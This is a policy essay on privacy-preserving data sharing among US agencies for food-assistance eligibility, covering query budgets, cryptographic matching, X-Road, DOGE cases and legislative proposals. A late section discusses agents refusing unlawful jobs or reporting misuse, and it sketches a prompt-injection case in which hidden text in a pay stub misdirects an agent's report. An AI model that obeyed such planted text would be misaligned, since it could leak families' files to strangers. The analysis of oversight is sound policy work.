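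Their clinic is the closest setting to food assistance. Urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar. In half the scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, which different agents might handle. In those scenarios, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded for 56.9% of patients and the coordinator for 92.6%. When all the facts arrived in one call, the teams succeeded for 92.8% and the coordinator for 96.8%. Scattered information therefore explains most of the gap between that model's teams and the coordinator. It explains less for Opus 5. In 80% of the cases its teams missed when facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get the appointment.

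Clear procedures removed the loss. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator did not have these instructions and might also improve with them. In another setting, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded when software stopped an agent from placing a group order until it had read its messages, compared with 45.5% when the researchers ran them again without that software.

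Neither study tested privacy. The people in *Worse Together* also wanted conflicting things, whereas the agencies would be working on the same family's application. But the remedies suggest a sensible rule for a benefits office: no agent may recommend a refusal until every agency has answered, and any case with a missing answer goes to a caseworker.

For routine cases, these experiments favour the fixed query service, because the agencies gain little from letting agents negotiate over the same few facts.

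### What seven answers reveal

The halving search that works against a custodian of tax records also works against a query service that lets the state choose the threshold. Suppose a yearly income lies somewhere between $0 and $128,000, and the true figure is $41,300:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Below $64,000? | Yes | $0 to $64,000 |
| Below $32,000? | No | $32,000 to $64,000 |
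| Below $48,000? | Yes | $32,000 to $48,000 |
| Below $40,000? | No | $40,000 to $48,000 |
| Below $44,000? | Yes | $40,000 to $44,000 |
| Below $42,000? | Yes | $40,000 to $42,000 |
| Below $41,000? | No | $41,000 to $42,000 |

After n questions, the range is 128,000 ÷ 2ⁿ dollars wide, so seven questions always narrow it to $1,000.

Allowing only the official limit would stop the search, but food assistance has no single limit for everyone. For the family of three with a disabled member, only the net limit of $2,277 applies. To check it, the state would have to add the family's $900 in deductions to that limit and ask whether gross income is at most $3,177. That figure varies by family, so the service has to accept a threshold from the state.

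The choice of question can also reveal information. If the state skips the gross test only for households with an elderly or disabled member, the tax agency can work out which households those are. The state could avoid this by always asking both questions, but then the two answers would place this family's income between $2,960 (the gross limit) and $3,177, a much narrower range than either answer gives alone.

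A query budget limits how many questions the service will answer about one household. With a budget of two, an agent can't carry out the seven-step search. The budget has to belong to the household rather than to each agent, because otherwise seven agents could ask one question each and share their answers. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with purchases, where two agents that may each buy one item can together buy two, although the user wanted only one. Their solution is a shared record in which checking the remaining allowance and reserving part of it happen as a single step. If an agent repeats a request after a network failure, the repeat should carry the same identifier as the original, so that the service could return the stored answer without counting a second question.

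Even a budget of two questions lets someone confirm a guess. Someone who suspects an income of exactly $41,300 can ask whether it is below $41,301 and then whether it is below $41,300. If the budget resets with each application, a dishonest caseworker can reset it by filing a false application. A budget for each household also doesn't stop someone from asking one question about every household in the state, much as Texas ran its voter list through SAVE. The tax agency would also need to cap the total number of questions from each office, based on how many applications that office normally receives.

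### Comparing lists without exchanging them

Some tasks require comparing whole lists of people. For example, states want to know whether anyone is collecting food assistance in more than one state. Normally one state would have to give its list to the other or to a central database. Private set intersection lets them find the names that appear on both lists without doing either.

Replacing each Social Security number with a scrambled code wouldn't be enough. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a computer could scramble them all and look up the codes. A common form of private set intersection uses secret keys instead:

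1. Both states turn each Social Security number into another number, x, by the same public method.
2. State A picks a secret number a, raises each x to the power a, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. It sends the results to State B.
3. State B raises these to its own secret power b and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own numbers to the power b and sends them in shuffled order.
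4. State A raises State B's numbers to the power a and looks for matches.

The method works because the order of the two powers doesn't matter:

(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

If x = 4, a = 3, b = 5 and the prime is 23, State A's first result is 18, because 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. 18⁵ then leaves 3. In the other order, 4⁵ leaves 12, and 12³ also leaves 3. A different person with x = 9 ends up with 6, so there is no match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can practically work backwards to x. State A learns which of its own recipients are on State B's list and how long that list is.

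Private set intersection doesn't check what each state puts in. State A could add the number of anyone its staff wanted to look up, so State B needs some assurance that the list contains only real recipients. Bad data is a bigger everyday problem. *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (Venzke, 2025), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes an existing program that matches food-assistance records between states. Directors of state programs told GAO that the program's data were often too old or not detailed enough for effective matching. Private set intersection would reproduce those errors and make them harder to notice, because neither state could check a match against the other's record.

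### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Secure multiparty computation lets several agencies calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to each other. Suppose three offices each hold one part of the family's gross monthly income of $3,100: $1,900 in wages, $700 in disability benefits and $500 in unemployment benefits.

Each office splits its figure into three shares. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that the shares add up to that figure, counting only the last four digits. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other offices.

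| Figure to hide | Share for the wage office | Share for the disability office | Share for the unemployment office |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | 4,210 | 8,035 | 9,655 |
| $700 | 3,318 | 6,107 | 1,275 |
| $500 | 7,742 | 915 | 1,843 |
| Last four digits of the column total | 5,270 | 5,057 | 2,773 |

Each office adds up its own column and announces the total. The three totals add up to 13,100, and the last four digits give the family's income, $3,100. The disability office has seen only one random-looking share of the family's wages, which reveals nothing about those wages. If the state needs only a yes or no, the offices can keep the column totals secret too and use a longer exchange to compare their sum with the limit.

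Any office can refuse by not taking part, which gives it a stronger veto than it has over data it has already handed to an agent. The main weakness is that the answer can reveal private figures. If the disability and unemployment offices combine their own figures, they can subtract them from the announced $3,100 and learn the wages. An office can also enter a wrong figure without the others noticing. A family that disputes the result needs to know which office's figure was wrong, so somebody must be able to open the original record and explain it.

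Institutions can also link files temporarily when researchers need to examine the linked data. Venzke favours a proposed National Secure Data Service, which would link federal data for one research project at a time, keep each project's data separate, and delete it afterwards. The service is intended for research and evaluation, so it would be better suited to studying whether food assistance is reaching disabled people than to making a decision about one family.

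### Estonia's X-Road

Estonia has connected its separate government registers since 2001. According to e-Estonia's *X-road*, each public authority runs its own computer systems, and a shared system called X-Road carries requests between them. A person can therefore give the state a fact once, and other authorities can reuse it.

According to X-Road's own account of its security, data passes directly from the organization that holds it to the one that requests it, without a central database of records. A central server lists the members. The sender signs each message, and the two parties keep the logs. Each provider decides which organizations may use its services, so joining gives a member no automatic access to data. X-Road resembles the fixed query service, except that many X-Road services return whole records.

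The National Audit Office's *Administration and reliability of X-Road* counted 2,741 services available through the system in December 2020 and nearly 133 million queries in one month. The central components had caused only one significant interruption in the previous three years. This is strong evidence that a government can work efficiently without putting its records in one place.

The evidence on misuse is less reassuring. X-Road checks access by organization, so the provider must rely on the requesting organization to control its own staff. The auditors found that some authorities had no agreements about how recipients could use their data, and that only a few members checked whether recipients followed the agreements that existed. None of the national authorities they audited checked a private company's security before agreeing to share data with it. Estonia also publishes statistics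 on X-Road traffic, which Nortal's *Methodology & limits* describes as counts of requests by organization and service. Outsiders could use them to spot a sudden rise in requests, but not to tell whether an official had a good reason to open a particular file.

A separate Estonian case shows why it matters what data a service can return. In 2025 Ülle Madise, the Chancellor of Justice, found that the Financial Intelligence Unit had viewed about 2,000 bank statements without legal authority. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the unit got them through a data exchange layer connected to a register used for enforcement. The law allowed the unit to see only basic account information, but the connection supplied full statements. The Ministry of Finance later drafted amendments to limit and clarify access, according to ERR News' *Justice chancellor*, and Madise objected that the bill was still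 unconstitutional. If the connection could have returned only basic account information, the statements would have stayed at the banks, regardless of what officials believed they were allowed to see.

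## Can a barrier hold against the institution that controls it?

A connection that returns only basic account information keeps full bank statements at the banks until somebody rewrites it. If the officials who want the statements also run the connection, they can have it rewritten. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument against technical compartments:

1. Whoever runs a computer system can change its permissions.
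2. The abuse that people most fear from joined records is one that senior officials order.
3. Senior officials control the people who run the system.

If all three are true, technical compartments can't contain the abuse that people fear most.

### How far the premises hold

An institution that controls permissions can loosen them itself, as the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did. SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reports that OPM gave 20 people administrator-level permissions without the required privacy training and without following least privilege. Administrators can often grant access to others, so one such decision can undo many narrow permissions.

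An institution can't remove a barrier on its own when a different institution runs the system. In May 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked the states for the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for or received SNAP food assistance. It cited Executive Order 14243 among its legal authorities and called each state "a SNAP information silo", according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a February 2026 blueprint for rewriting the Privacy Act. USDA had to ask because it couldn't change the permissions on the states' computers, and attorneys general from 21 states went to court over the request.

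The claim about orders from the top fits the wartime census list, the White House's requests for tax files and the exchanges of 2025. It doesn't fit the IRS employees who looked up people they knew, or the hackers who broke into OPM. Technical limits can still help against thieves, snoops and hijacked agents, even if they can't stop the people in charge. Officials seldom order something they regard as abuse. Robodebt was meant to recover overpayments, and the voter checks were meant to keep the rolls accurate. Purposes like these make the orders easier for staff to obey.

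Even if all three premises hold, an official still has to remove the barrier, which takes time and may leave evidence. Evidence alone is not enough, because a court may act too late, as one did with the taxpayer addresses that the IRS sent to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A better test of any arrangement is whether somebody outside the institution would find out and could object before the data moved.

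### Moving control elsewhere

| Arrangement | What an official would have to do to defeat it | How visible that would be |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal custodian | Persuade or pressure the custodian, or get a law that overrides it | The custodian knows before any data moves |
| Key split between two bodies | Win over both bodies, or copy records while staff have them unlocked | The second body sees a request, but perhaps nobody sees the copying |
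| Logs sent to an outside inspector | Stop the logging, filter the entries or use a system that keeps none | The inspector may see a gap, usually after the data has moved |
| Deletion | Extend the retention period, keep a secret copy or collect the data again | A new rule may be public, but a secret copy isn't |
| Criminal penalties | Obtain a legal opinion that permits the act, block a prosecution or get a pardon | A pardon is usually public, but a decision not to prosecute may not be |
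| Suits by the people affected | Hide the disclosure, or argue that nobody suffered a legal injury | Very visible once somebody sues, often too late |

The dispute over food-assistance data is the best recent evidence for keeping data with separate custodians. *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that Judge Maxine Chesney blocked USDA from trying to collect the data from the 21 states that had sued. In the case of Medicaid, by contrast, the federal health department already held the data and had agreed to share it with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A judge temporarily stopped the sharing for 20 states, but only after it had begun.

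State custody offers limited protection because any state that wants to cooperate can hand over its files. USDA also told states to work through the companies that process their benefit payments, and a company with federal contracts may be less willing than an attorney general to refuse. State custody does not protect families from the state itself, either.

Splitting a key gives a second body a veto without giving it the records. Suppose an agency encrypts a full copy of its case files with the key 7305. It keeps the number 4912, gives an outside inspector 2393 and erases the key. Adding the two numbers restores it:

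4912 + 2393 = 7305

If the agency picked its number at random and the key is the last four digits of the two numbers' sum, someone who has only one number can't tell which four-digit key is more likely. Real keys are far too long to guess. Whoever adds the numbers learns the key, so the inspector's own equipment should unlock the records and release only those the inspector has approved.

Requiring an inspector's approval would suit rare requests for a whole database better than daily casework. An inspector who had to approve thousands of household checks a day would soon automate the approvals. The agency could let caseworkers open one file at a time without approval, but then an official could copy the whole database over time unless the software also limited the total number of files opened.

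USDA's National Accuracy Clearinghouse looks for people enrolled in food assistance in more than one state. States convert each person's name, birth date and Social Security number into a code and send only the code, so the clearinghouse never stores the originals. It started in February 2024, and Trahan's office reports that 11 states use it and that USDA expects the rest to join by October 2027. The codes protect people well against a thief who knows nothing about them, but the federal government already has the same three facts for most residents. It could convert its own lists in the same way and compare the codes, unless the states mix in a secret that federal officials don't hold.

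Deletion is the strongest of the six protections if it happens in time, because an institution can't misuse deleted data, just as it can't misuse data it never collected. But deletion can hurt families, who may need an old file to contest a debt, as many people did under Robodebt. Deleting the original also does little about copies. POGO reports that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) copied Social Security information on more than 300 million people to a separate cloud server. In the OPM case, the plaintiffs still want any copies held by DOGE staff erased, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) reports that the government argues no further relief is needed.

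The Privacy Act's criminal penalties are weak. An official who knowingly and willfully makes a forbidden disclosure commits a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, whether the disclosure covers one person or 60 million. An official with a lawyer's memo approving the disclosure can say he didn't know it was forbidden. Trahan's office suggests penalties that rise with the number of records, but concedes that a President could pardon the offenders. A later administration could still prosecute anyone who wasn't pardoned, which may worry junior staff more than the people giving the orders.

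Lawsuits by the people affected have done more, although the Privacy Act makes them difficult. For most violations, the Act provides only money damages, and only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court limited those damages to proven economic harm, so people who suffered only fear or humiliation get nothing. People who want to stop an exchange usually have to rely on a general law about agency decisions. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has doubted that they can use that law for Privacy Act violations, and that having their records opened to DOGE is an injury that lets them sue.

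A bill introduced on December 3, 2026, would let courts use the Privacy Act itself to order agencies to stop unlawful data sharing, according to *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (Office of Congresswoman April McClain Delaney, 2026). That would remove one of the government's best procedural defences, but people would still need to learn about an exchange before they could ask a judge to stop it.

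### Staff who refuse

Senior officials have never entirely controlled the people who run the system, contrary to the sceptic's remaining premise. A census director opposed opening his records before the war, an IRS commissioner locked the White House's list in a safe, and an acting commissioner resigned over the agreement with ICE. IRS lawyers had advised that the agreement probably broke privacy law, according to POGO.

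A large staff makes some resistance likely. If an order needs n people and each independently has a chance p of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of objecting, an order that needs 40 people has about an 87% chance of meeting an objection, while one that needs only two has about a 10% chance. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues influence one another, and a determined official can pick staff who will comply.

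Objections can also fail. The census got a new director who supported disclosure, and the IRS sent the addresses after its acting head had left. Refusal alone looks like a fairly weak barrier unless the person who refuses is hard to replace. But a single employee can expose a misuse of data by telling a court or a newspaper. Much of what Congress knows about DOGE's handling of data came from whistleblowers, including one who alleged that DOGE engineers had taken gigabytes of sensitive data from the National Labor Relations Board. The formula therefore describes the chance of a leak better than the chance of stopping an order.

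If agents do the work, fewer people need to know about it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead and IT program manager at USDA, said in October 2026 that staffing and budget cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people involved. One official's opinion doesn't show that agencies are abandoning review, but Rojas's department oversees food assistance.

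Rojas also wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and the department to monitor its networks continuously. These are sensible precautions against a hijacked agent, but they offer little protection against the department's own leaders, who set the privileges and decide who sees the monitoring results.

The reviewers that agencies stand to lose may understand a job as a whole even if they don't check each case. A single ICE employee received all of the IRS's responses and can't have studied each one. But a clerk told to approve a list of every household with an insecure immigration status knows what the list is for and can tell someone.

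### Agents that refuse

Developers could build an agent to refuse such a job. In some respects it would be more dependable than a clerk, since it has no salary to lose and can compare every request with the law. But all 10,000 copies would refuse or comply together, depending on whether the developers got it right. If they got it wrong, the formula would no longer help, because copies of one model given the same order aren't independent.

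An agent's owner can retrain it, replace it or change its instructions. An instruction to protect privacy made one model in Ko and colleagues' experiment far less likely to identify people, but whoever writes such an instruction can delete it just as easily. An owner could also divide a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces or do the job without the agent. Project Match, for example, needed no language model. An agent's refusal is therefore a real obstacle only to work that needs judgement, such as reading thousands of case notes for hints about immigration status.

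Replacing a model is also easier to hide than dismissing a person. A dismissed official remembers the order and can testify about it, whereas an agency can delete a model that refused, along with its logs. For a refusal to constrain the agency, an outside body would have to approve changes to the model and its instructions, as the inspector approves the use of a split key. The company hosting the model could do this, since it might notice the change and decline the work, but the agency could then move to another supplier or run an openly available model on its own computers.

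An agent that reports misuse needs somewhere outside the agency to send the report. Attackers might exploit this by hiding text in a pay stub to convince the agent that a stranger's address belongs to the inspector. The agent could also mistake a lawful request for misuse and disclose a family's file in its report. It would be safer for ordinary software to send a fixed notice to a fixed address, giving only the type of task and the number of records. The owner could still cut the connection, but if the software sent a notice every hour, the inspector would see that the notices had stopped.

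### Trahan's blueprint

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants Congress to hold much of this outside control. Her blueprint would first abolish the Privacy Act's "need to know" and "routine use" exceptions. The Treasury Department argued that DOGE had a need to know its payment records because a presidential order had told DOGE to improve software across the government. By that reasoning, DOGE needed access to nearly every government system. The Act doesn't require agencies to keep an account of what they disclose under the "need to know" exception.

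Routine use has become a way to change the rules across agencies all at once. In March 2025 a separate order, Executive Order 14249, told agencies to add a routine use that lets them send records to the Treasury to prevent fraud and improper payments. The Office of Management and Budget later supplied the wording. Preventing improper payments is a worthwhile aim, but Trahan's office argues that Congress should be the one to authorize an exception that broad.

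In place of the two exceptions, an agency could use personal data only for a purpose that a statute authorizes or one on a short list in the Act, such as responding to a data breach. A President could no longer create a purpose by executive order. The rules would be stricter for purposes that could do more harm, regardless of where the records were held, so combining files within a large department such as DHS would fall under the same rules as exchanging them between departments.

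Rules based on purpose would also close a gap that AI widens. The present Act's definition of "system of records" excludes files that staff don't search by name or another identifier. A commission reported in 1977 that the Veterans Administration had produced lists of names for another agency by searching for a psychiatric diagnosis and an age. An agent can search by description as easily as by name, so an agency could put notes in a system that nobody searches by name and avoid many of the Act's duties.

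Trahan's office complains just as strongly that the Act obstructs harmless uses. The Act applies the same requirements to a routine personnel database as to an investigative one, and the public notices often take months or years to update. The office argues that agencies facing deadlines therefore buy data from brokers instead of asking another agency. The Labor Department, for example, gave the data company LexisNexis a $1.2 billion contract for preventing unemployment fraud, which it later cut to $528 million. The size of such contracts doesn't show that the Privacy Act caused them. The complaint about delay is more convincing, because honest officials have a reason to look for exceptions to a rule that takes years to satisfy.

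The blueprint would drop the consent requirement for low-risk uses and merge the notices into one public inventory. It would also abolish the data integrity boards created in 1988, on the grounds that offices approve each other's proposals to get their own approved. This could work well for the food-assistance agent. The Social Security Administration could answer an income question under the statutory purpose of deciding eligibility, but searching the same files for people to deport would require a separate purpose.

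Congress itself would have to rate the harm and risk of every purpose. That is an enormous job, and Congress hasn't restructured the Act in fifty years. The agencies would still run the software that enforces the purposes. Trahan's office takes Estonia as a model and quotes a former Estonian official who calls its system "a machine-enforced separation of powers", but Estonia's software didn't stop its Financial Intelligence Unit from viewing full bank statements.

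The blueprint proposes an office in the legislative branch to watch the agencies. The office would automatically receive logs, usage figures and notices when data leaves from systems doing high-risk work. It could also have read-only accounts on the systems and place staff inside an agency during an investigation. The argument for locating it in Congress is strong, since President Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general within days of starting his second term.

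This plan has two large weaknesses. Software would remove classified or privileged entries before sending the logs, so officials could hide a search by classifying it. Numbering every entry would at least let the inspectors count what was missing. The office's legal opinions wouldn't bind anyone, so the office could embarrass an agency but not stop it. Telemetry would be much more useful if the notice came before a bulk transfer and a judge could act on it. The blueprint does propose letting courts halt unlawful processing and order agencies to delete the data and any AI models built from it.

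The proposals also mainly concern civilian programs and largely leave aside the special problems of law enforcement and intelligence. They would restrict what the IRS or a benefits agency could give to ICE, but would do much less to limit how ICE uses records it already has.

### The bill to make the order permanent

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill in December 2025 that takes the opposite approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Eliminating Information Silos Act of 2025* (2025) has one operative sentence, which would give Executive Order 14243 "the force and effect of law". The latest action LegiList lists for the bill is its referral to a committee on the day Houchin introduced it.

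A supporter of the bill could argue that agencies won't invest in shared systems if the next President can cancel the policy with a signature. Even POGO, which condemns the order, accepts that data silos should be addressed, though it would start by improving the data and replacing outdated systems. But the bill adds no safeguards to the order, such as a public list of the officials who get access.

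The bill might change less than its title suggests, because the order's main commands apply only as far as other laws allow. Government lawyers could still argue that Congress had endorsed wide data sharing, and a court would have to weigh that argument against the Privacy Act.

It would matter more if Congress also adopted Trahan's rules. Agencies would then need a statutory purpose, and this bill would supply "waste, fraud, and abuse", which could cover nearly any file that involves money. Moving control to Congress protects people only while Congress keeps the purposes narrow, and Congress itself opened census records in 1942. Houchin's and McClain Delaney's bills will both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first.
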